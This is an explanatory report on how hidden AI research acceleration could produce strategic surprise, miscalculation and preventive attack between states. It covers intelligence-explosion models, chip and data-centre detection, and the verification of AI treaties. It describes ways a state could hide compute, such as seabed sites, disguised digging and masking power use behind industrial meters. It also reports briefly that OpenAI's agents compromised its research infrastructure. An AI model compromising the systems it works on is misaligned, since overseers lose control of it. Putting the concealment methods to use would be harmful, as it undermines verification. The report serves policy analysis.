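# Hidden AI research acceleration and the risk of surprise, miscalculation and preventive attack between states

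## How could hidden AI progress lead to conflict between states?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own systems to do part of the research behind the next generation. Much of this work happens in private, on models that the public has never used and governments may know little about. Some scholars of AI policy and international relations argue that this hidden progress makes conflict between great powers more likely, above all between the United States and China, which lead in AI. One state might pull far ahead without warning, or its rival might wrongly believe that it had. In either case, the rival might attack while it still could, for fear of falling behind.

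The argument runs through five claims:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. Much of that speed-up can stay hidden from outsiders.
3. A hidden lead could grow large enough to shift the balance of power between states.
4. Rivals who cannot see the truth will sometimes miss a real lead and sometimes imagine one.
5. Fear of falling permanently behind can make attack look better than waiting.

Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. Research might speed up, but the news might leak immediately. A lead might stay secret but be too small to matter, and a government that saw itself falling behind might negotiate or spy rather than fight. How fast AI improves and how much a laboratory can conceal are facts about technology and companies, but whether a rival panics depends on what its leaders believe, so it can panic over a lead that does not exist.

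### Where the argument came from

The statistician I. J. Good discussed an "intelligence explosion" as early as 1965, according to pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. The strategic side of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world. Bostrom thought that news would have plenty of time to get out if machines took decades to go from human ability to something far beyond it, but that a small group of insiders might keep the secret if this took months or years. He also expected governments to take an interest, and thought that a powerful state unable to acquire a foreign project might destroy it.

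Policymakers took up the question about a decade later. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches capable humans at most mental work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a bid for AI dominance would provoke rivals, and described a deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage such a bid. People at AI companies have since joined the debate, with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic among those who signed *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which urges states to reduce the risk of conflict. The newest academic statement of the argument, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum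 and Dung, 2026), discusses it alongside older theories of why shifts in power cause wars.

### AI speeds up AI research

AI research acceleration is the speed-up in AI progress that comes from using AI systems to do AI research. Older technologies have had similar feedback loops. For example, engineers design better computer chips using software that runs on existing chips. But AI systems may come to do far more of the work in AI research than computers have done in chip design.

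AI systems already do a good deal of AI research and development. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that its systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for every workday of human labour. In October those agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

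All of this measures effort and tasks, not how much faster the models improve. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind such numbers, because the tasks that agents do worst take up a growing share of researchers' time and because computing power limits what anyone can test. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities. The claim therefore looks sound in its modest form, but the size of the speed-up is still uncertain.

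The argument about war usually depends on a stronger assumption, an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so fast that capability rises very steeply. Chan and colleagues describe it as years of progress packed into months or less. Better systems add to the automated research workforce, which then builds better systems. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The balance between these two effects is called the "returns to research effort", or *r*. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, keeps its pace if *r* equals 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. The middle case resembles a savings account with a fixed interest rate, while an explosion resembles an account whose interest rate rises with the balance.

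Chan and colleagues use estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three branches of AI research. The estimates rest on little data, and the calculation leaves out other things that could slow progress, such as scarce computing power and training runs that last three months or more. Chan and colleagues also judge that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion, though they think the newest systems are getting close.

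The term "recursive self-improvement" can mislead because it often means an intelligence explosion, but people in the industry also use it for the milder loop that already exists. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". A foreign intelligence officer who read that sentence could conclude that an intelligence explosion was beginning, or that Amodei meant only the milder loop.

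An intelligence explosion that ran its course would end in superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs have been that much better than grandmasters for years, but only at chess. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, only two of whom clearly dismissed the premise that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. This is evidence that the field takes the idea seriously, but only weak evidence that the idea is right.

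### Much of the speed-up can stay hidden

Ordinary business practice can keep AI progress hidden. A company normally uses a new system internally before selling access to it, and has commercial reasons to say little in the meantime. Chan and colleagues conclude that companies could automate much of their research "without external visibility". They find that existing reporting laws either fail to cover internal research use properly or do not specify what a company must report. The gap between what companies have and what they sell may also be widening. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe internal models that many employees at the two companies no longer think can be released safely.

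Some evidence suggests that states could learn about a rival's hidden AI progress. The companies published the figures above voluntarily, and a rival can read them too. Secrets also leak. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from most of the American public and much of Congress, but Soviet spies inside the project sent the design to Moscow. Outsiders still lack a dependable view, because companies choose which numbers to publish and no general rule stops them from withholding the numbers when they become most interesting.

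Because companies do most frontier research, a government may not know how far its own firms have got. With nuclear weapons, the state owned the bomb project, so its leaders could find out what they had. With AI, a president could tell a foreign counterpart in good faith that no American laboratory had made a breakthrough, and be wrong. This gap in knowledge also complicates verification, which means checking that another party's statements about its AI activity are true. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases to count missiles, but a government cannot easily offer a rival that kind of access to AI work it has never inspected itself.

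### A hidden lead could shift the balance of power

Between states, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let a state conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is the standard Cold War example, but even that is open to dispute. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had used its first few bombs on Soviet cities and quickly built more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and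 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence could give a state a greater advantage than the early atomic bomb did, because it would speed up all later military innovation and so provide a stream of new weapons instead of a single one. They distinguish an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure, from a "strategic monopoly" that upends the nuclear balance. A state might gain such a monopoly by finding every enemy submarine and mobile launcher, or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

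Several things could prevent this. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them, and others' view that espionage would soon wipe out any lead. New weapons also need physical experiments and supply chains, which don't speed up just because software does. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the 2014 discussion, agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. His condition seems right, because a slow lead gives rivals time to notice, copy and adapt. The claim about power therefore depends heavily on the claims about speed and secrecy.

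### Rivals will miss real leads and imagine false ones

A strategic surprise is a development that upsets a state's security and that the state failed to prepare for, whether or not there were signs. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) collects cases in which states missed a real advance and cases in which they believed in one that did not exist. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American intelligence had expected one. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but American forces found no such programme after the invasion.

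More information does not always prevent the first kind of error. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it shocked American policymakers but hardly surprised AI researchers, who had followed the company's public research. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame a lack of regular contact between officials and researchers. The same lack of contact could just as well make officials late to learn of an unpublished advance at home.

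Both errors are easier to make with AI because, unlike planes and missiles, it "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. Tests of what a model can do are often imprecise, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. They might then go to war, each expecting to win.

Being surprised by a rival's capabilities is a different problem from misreading its intent. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles but did not expect it to send them to Cuba. Similarly, a government might know exactly how many chips a rival's data centres contain and still not know whether the rival is using them to design drugs or to prepare an attack on the government's radar. In Iraq, the two problems occurred together. Analysts took Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors, his past use of chemical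 weapons and his record of deception as signs that he still had something to hide. A company that guards its research from competitors could give a foreign government the same impression.

AI programmes can create a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to feel safe make another feel threatened and may lead it to take similar steps. If a government builds an AI programme to protect itself against falling behind, a rival may interpret the programme as an attempt to gain a permanent lead.

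### Fear could make attack look better than waiting

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it had produced a bomb, which Hendrycks and colleagues offer as a precedent for attacks on AI projects. A pre-emptive attack responds to a belief that the rival is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, though historians still argue about how close Egypt was to attacking. Writing on AI blurs this distinction. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals may take "preemptive action" against a state on its way to a decisive lead, but by these definitions most of what they describe is preventive, because the targeted state has not moved to attack and may never do so.

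A state may not believe a rival's promise of good behaviour, even a sincere one, because the rival cannot bind itself not to exploit power it gains later. This is known as a commitment problem. At Reykjavik in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share the missile-defence technology that the United States hoped to develop, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him. Reagan may well have meant it, but he could not have forced a later president, in sole possession of a working shield, to keep the promise. Such doubts can lead to war, for reasons this report explains later.

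Crisis stability, the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first, affects how dangerous these fears become. Bombers parked in the open invite a first strike because an attacker can destroy them on the runway, while submarines hidden at sea do not. AI could weaken stability if leaders believed that a rival would soon be able to find the submarines. Rendall and colleagues note that such worries could make states quick to attack even if they were unfounded. Time also matters because human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) observes, and diplomacy is among the slower ones.

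The claim that a state would attack a rival's AI programme is probably the most doubtful in the chain. Rendall and colleagues take the danger seriously, but they give several reasons why states might hold back. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might fail to destroy the programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues' main reply is that the United States did risk nuclear war over Cuba, and that a government might do so again if the other side's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

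That reply creates some difficulty for the whole argument, since a perfectly hidden intelligence explosion would give no rival a reason to strike. The danger arises when a government learns enough to be frightened but can't tell whether its fear is justified.

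## How large a lead could be built in secret?

Analysts usually measure a lead in AI by the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader's current position. Suppose one state is three months ahead of another, both have been moving at the same pace, and the leader then secretly triples its pace for six months. Measured at the old pace, the leader makes eighteen months of progress while its rival makes six, so the lead grows from three months to fifteen. If the leader works only 1.2 times as fast as before, it makes 7.2 months of progress and ends 4.2 months ahead, a change so small that both sides might miss it.

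In other cases too, the lead equals the original lead plus the difference between the two sides' paces (as multiples of the old pace) times the number of months. An acceleration that both sides share therefore adds nothing to the gap. A smaller acceleration can add as much as a larger one if it lasts longer. Against a rival still at the old pace, a pace of 1.5 held for two years adds twelve months, the same as a tripled pace held for six months. The result can overstate how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current position. A follower that acquired the same tools and tripled its own pace would cover fifteen months of ground in five, though the leader would also have advanced by then.

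### From private use to a lead

A laboratory has a head start while it alone has a new model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model dates from 7 April 2026, but the company did not open Mythos to the public until June (Chow, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, 2026). A laboratory that advances at three times the old pace and withholds a model for two months hides progress that would once have taken six months. Laboratories will hide more progress if safety concerns lead them to keep models internal for longer, as Mills's account of unreleased systems suggests they may.

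*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), which Rendall and colleagues cite, describes how the gain can feed back through software, chip design and chip production. A laboratory can use AI's software improvements, such as more efficient ways to train the next model or better tools for it, on chips it already owns. A better chip design has to be manufactured before it speeds anything up. Expanding production means installing machines and often constructing buildings, which takes years and involves many suppliers. A secret lead built in six months would therefore have to come almost entirely from software. Over several years chips could matter more, and a country with strong manufacturing might overtake one that had led in software.

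### How much faster research has become

Public benchmarks show what a model can do but not how much AI is speeding up AI development. Measuring that speedup requires evidence from inside the companies, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

OpenAI's November 2026 figures count tasks. Besides the doubling on two-to-four-hour tasks, the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished unaided rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For a similar analysis in September, OpenAI had used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded and had left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also changed what they delegated during the year, so part of the rise may reflect better choices of tasks. Agents also performed unevenly, succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing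 at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

This unevenness limits the speed-up. If agents did four fifths of a project instantly, the remaining fifth would still take as long as before, so the project would finish at most five times as fast. For the same reason, the amount of code produced is a poor guide to the speed-up. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output, provided that the new code is as good as the old. But Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double only if staff worked about five times as fast, because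 computing power and other inputs would not speed up with them.

The most direct measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on tasks with clear goals, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

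Scores can also rise faster for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. The research group Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to climb 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes that jump, which therefore cannot explain the current acceleration. METR is also confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance, as Lorica reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

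The size of the effect depends heavily on how one draws the trend. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods and drops to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview model, estimates that growth becomes 1.86 times as fast if the trend bends at the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, and 4.28 times as fast if it bends at the next model, Opus 4.6.

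Contrary evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which in October 2026 reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. AI may have been doing much of the work without speeding up overall progress, or the situation may have changed within weeks. A foreign analyst would have little evidence for a numerical estimate of Google's pace.

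The table applies several of these rates to a state that starts three months ahead of a rival whose pace does not change.

| Leader's pace | Lead after six months | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old pace | 4.2 months | 5.4 months |
| 1.4 times | 5.4 months | 7.8 months |
| 1.9 times | 8.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 3 times | 15 months | 27 months |

A tripled pace of research is at the edge of what the best evidence allows for one company today, and about 1.9 times the normal pace is a better guess. At 1.9 times, a state would need a little over a year to build a fifteen-month lead, assuming its rival's research gained no speed from AI. That assumption is unlikely to hold if the rival has capable models of its own.

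Anthropic let METR publish its verdict but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In August the company had said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the unpublished version of the same report called a figure above 2 plausible, as Brinsa recounted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. An outsider who relied on the August statement would have been nearly right about the speedup but too sure that it was below 2.

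### Chinese laboratories

Either side could be the one that accelerates. In March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year. Speaking at the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology event in China, Luo told an audience full of policymakers and investors that there was already "an implementable and actionable path" to models that improve themselves, Chow reports. By June, other leading Chinese companies and researchers were also beginning to discuss the subject.

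Luo's remark is evidence of intent but does not give a speed. If Chinese laboratories also reached 1.9 times their old pace, a three-month American lead would stay at three months. If they reached 1.9 while American laboratories managed only 1.2, the lead would vanish in a little over four months and China would then pull ahead. An American official who knew only the American figure, however exactly, could not tell whether the lead was holding or shrinking.

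### Could the feedback run away?

So far the pace has risen once and then stayed constant. In an intelligence explosion it would keep rising, so the lead would grow faster every month.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual model before criticising it. In this model, the available research labour is the efficiency of AI systems, *A*, multiplied by the computing power devoted to research. More labour helps less than proportionally because researchers duplicate each other's work, so its effect is proportional to labour raised to a power λ (lambda) of at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as *A* rises, at a rate measured by β (beta). If computing power stays fixed, the speed of improvement is proportional to *A* raised to the power 1 + λ − β.

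Each doubling of *A* takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, doubling *A* makes improvement 2.3 times as fast. The next doubling requires only twice as much improvement, so it takes less time. With β at 0.8, improvement becomes only 1.7 times as fast, so the next doubling takes longer. Chan and colleagues describe the first case, an explosion, as *r* above 1.

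Taken literally, the first case leads to infinite capability on a definite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this, and shows that it depends on the "generation time", the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, which the model leaves out. If the first loop took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many loops would fit into four years. In practice a training run or a chip factory needs some minimum time, and any minimum rules out the infinite result. Growth could still be faster than exponential, which Ord regards as the normal outcome when each generation improves the next by more than a fixed proportion.

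How much progress a state could make in secret depends heavily on how long each generation of AI takes to develop. Suppose that each generation doubles the pace of research. If a generation takes three months, six months of secrecy allow for two generations, the first at twice the old pace and the second at four times. Together they yield what would have been eighteen months of progress at the old pace, or three times the old pace on average. If a generation takes one month, the same six months yield 126 months of progress, more than a decade's worth. Some cycles of improvement could be that short, for example when an AI system improves the software that connects it to its tools, but it is doubtful that such small changes could double the pace every time.

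The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest sceptical pieces, gives reasons to expect less: good ideas become harder to find, one slow stage can hold up an entire process, and exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady improvement in what computers can do. A laboratory that became far more efficient might therefore end up with models that were much cheaper but only somewhat cleverer. Ord similarly concedes that the standard model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour but is little guide to its intelligence.

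The need to run experiments also limits a secret lead. AI can quickly propose many ways to train a model, but testing them takes computing power. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power also grew a great deal in that time, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from AI. Fast research can also go wrong. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. A state racing in secret might skip such a pause and build its lead on systems it did not fully control.

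According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's finding is a good reason to doubt that secret leads will stay as small as 4.2 months. But an explosion depends on whether the next doubling comes sooner or later than the last, and we can't tell that from one measured doubling.

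Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted an expert workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that the participants disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. They held different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the disagreement. Someone who thinks that writing code was the main obstacle can see METR's doubling as the start of runaway acceleration, while someone who thinks that judgement and experiments are scarce can see it as a one-time gain from easier coding, after which those two limit progress. CSET warns that an explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or rule out, and calls automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise.

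### What wears a lead down

Theft is the quickest way to close a gap. A trained model is a set of files, and a spy who copied them could erase a fifteen-month lead in a day. To stay level, the spy's government would need enough chips to use the stolen model for research at the leader's pace. Otherwise it would return to its old pace, and a leader moving three times as fast would pull ahead by two months every month. Similarly, the Soviet Union had the stolen American design for the atomic bomb but still took four years to test one, because it had to produce the plutonium.

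A thief might not need to steal the whole model. Anthropic's reason for its redactions implies that even a description of its evidence could help a competitor, and a description is much easier to smuggle out than a large set of files.

Knowledge also spreads when people move. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to China, where he later led the missile programme. AI researchers often move between American companies, which spreads ideas within the United States faster than it spreads them to China. Automation could reduce this spread, because a laboratory where AI did most of the research would need fewer people who understood the work, leaving fewer for a rival to recruit.

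Rivals also learn from what a laboratory publishes or sells. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability. Simply knowing that the approach worked helped. Competitors cannot get that hint from a secret model or train their own models on its answers, while the laboratory that built it can still read everyone else's papers. Secrecy therefore protects a lead as well as hiding it, and rivals would probably take longer to match a hidden model than they have taken to match public ones.

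Slow adoption limits what a state can do with its lead. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who stress that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. If both sides need three years to turn a new capability into a weapon, the gap between them stays the same, but the follower has three years to notice the work and copy it. The state with the better technology may also use it less effectively than its rival. In 1940 many French tanks had thicker armour and heavier guns than their German opponents, but France fell in six weeks to an army that had organised its tanks and aircraft to fight together.

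Cyberweapons are the main exception. A state can use new attack software within days of its AI finding a weakness, without building a factory or retraining an army. A lead of a few months is too short to produce a new missile, but it could be long enough to break into the networks that a rival's forces depend on.

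## What can a state see of a rival's AI research?

If a lead of a few months is enough for a cyberattack, a government has only those months to notice the lead. Its intelligence agencies can watch the chips a rival buys, the data centres it builds and the electricity they use. They can also follow its researchers, read its papers, test its released models and recruit spies. The physical signs are the easiest to see, but they mostly show how much research a rival could do, not how fast that research is going.

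### Chips

Frontier AI research needs specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, so sales records cover much of the world's supply. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

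Smuggling makes the count of China's AI chips less certain. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. These chips could have supplied 1% to 40% of the computing power for AI training that China acquired that year. Smuggling at the top of that range could support a large secret programme.

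Purchases are also easy to misread. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that China had not yet bought any of the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. His explanation is that Beijing apparently wants to build up its domestic chip industry, even if that means shortages. An analyst might instead conclude that China had lost interest in frontier AI or had a secret supply of chips. Lohn warns against assuming that China shares America's fixation on the cutting edge.

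Even an exact count of a laboratory's chips would not show how well the laboratory uses them. In testimony to a House committee the same month, Kyle Chan described how Chinese companies short of computing power had turned to better algorithms and engineering.

### Data centres and electricity

A large data centre is hard to hide from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. They use the number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much heat the building can shed, and from that its power use and roughly how many chips it holds. Permits can confirm the figures and often name the owner. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval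 from 30% to 79%.

Most sites in the database are American. Many governments elsewhere publish fewer permits, and Chinese substations are often indoors. Chinese analysts can therefore probably learn more from public sources about American data centres than American analysts can about Chinese ones.

Satellite images are best at showing construction. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the developer's press releases. In April 2025 the developer announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations. The steel was still only nearing completion in August. FAS considers such images poorly suited to finding unknown sites or following work inside finished ones, because little changes on the outside after construction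 ends.

A data center keeps using electricity after construction ends. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draw about 130 megawatts. The local power company would almost certainly notice a customer that large, but a foreign government would have to steal the company's data or persuade someone to share it. A state could also keep the site off the grid, for example by using nuclear reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, which can produce that much electricity.

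### What happens inside

Outsiders can be unsure who uses a data centre even when nobody is hiding it. Epoch AI estimates that Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips and supplies them with 237 megawatts, but it labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative".

Even an analyst who knew who was using a data centre could not see what they were using it for. The same chips can train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and the operator can switch between these tasks without moving anything that a satellite could photograph. Electricity meters can help a little if they take readings often enough. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), the pattern of power use over time can distinguish training from inference, which is the running of a trained model. But AI agents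 doing research are themselves trained models, so much of automated research is inference too. The power use of a building full of agents improving training code might look much like that of one full of agents answering customers' questions.

Algorithms leave even fewer traces. A better training method can fit in a short document and requires no equipment deliveries. The quickest route to a secret lead is through software on chips a laboratory already owns. A laboratory could triple its pace this way without changing its chip count, buildings or electricity bill.

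### Could a covert data centre stay hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliably detecting a data centre by satellite at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a twelve-metre container. Intelligence agencies may do better than this limit, which rests on one open-source test. In that test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

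These results apply to owners who are not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a determined owner could hide 10,000 H100s and perhaps 100,000, though hiding the larger number would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a seabed site with 100,000 H100s is technically feasible, but that large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs, which are extremely difficult under water. Satellites would probably detect the construction, but the finished site would be much harder to find. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and its owner could disguise the digging as mining.

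A state could also train one model across many small sites. Parshall calculates that a site with 16 H100s would use about 26 kilowatts, as much as twenty American households. It would run day and night, unlike most shops and offices, so it would stand out if it had its own meter. The power company in British Columbia found illegal cannabis farms that used about this much power by comparing the electricity entering parts of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut electricity theft by more than 80%.

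Hiding the chips' power use behind a larger customer's meter works better. Parshall estimates that about fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to mask 20,000 H100s, and inspectors would have to visit them to rule out hidden chips. These detection methods depend on the power company's records, so they are more useful to a government policing its own territory, or to a rival with permission to inspect, than to a foreign spy.

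The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Both figures assume a US-China agreement under which each side helps to find the chips. Without such an agreement, China could presumably hide more. The group says that its members' intuitions differed and that it remains quite uncertain.

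One per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count is about 200,000. Parshall calculates that 20,000 H100s could complete a very large training run in two years. A covert project could therefore do serious work, though with far fewer chips than the leading companies have. A state that wanted to use more chips could do its secret research in a publicly known data centre.

### People, papers and released models

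Hiring can reveal a new project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that American intelligence keep lists of the most important Chinese AI organisations and researchers. If a dozen specialists in one technique suddenly left their universities for an unnamed employer, someone with such a list might notice. Hiring becomes a weaker sign as AI does more of the research, because a laboratory can then expand by running more agents instead of recruiting people.

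A state can learn about a rival's research from what the rival's scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme. The same inference would be risky with AI, since companies also withhold their methods to stay ahead of competitors.

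A released model is the most direct public evidence of a laboratory's ability, but it shows what the laboratory could do when it finished the model, which may have been months before the release. It can also overstate what the laboratory could have built by itself, if the model was trained on answers from another laboratory's models. In a February 2026 memo described by Mahmood, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using this method, called "distillation", with American models.

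Human sources can report what none of the other signs show, such as a new algorithm, an unreleased result or a leader's plans. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important by filling the information environment with noise and disinformation. But agencies can take years to recruit a well-placed source, and sources can be wrong or dishonest. China may also have good opportunities to spy. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report on this vulnerability that circulated in the White House.

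### Why there is no fallout to detect

Moscow had not announced the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, but it could not stop the wind from carrying radioactive particles far beyond Soviet territory. In the following weeks, American and British weather aircraft collected some of these particles on paper filters. Chemical analysis showed that they came from a bomb and roughly when it had exploded.

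According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, nothing similar is likely to happen with superintelligence. A model can improve without anything leaving the building. There may also be no single moment to detect, as there is when a bomb explodes. An AI system might become better than people at one kind of research after another, and even its developers might disagree about when a feedback loop had begun. This is a problem for MAIM, because a rival can't sabotage a bid for dominance that it doesn't recognise in time.

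### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. According to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, the company claimed that R1 could compete with OpenAI's o1 at a much lower cost. A week later, the chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Langan Riekhof and Lin call the episode a strategic shock because it overturned the assumption that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale.

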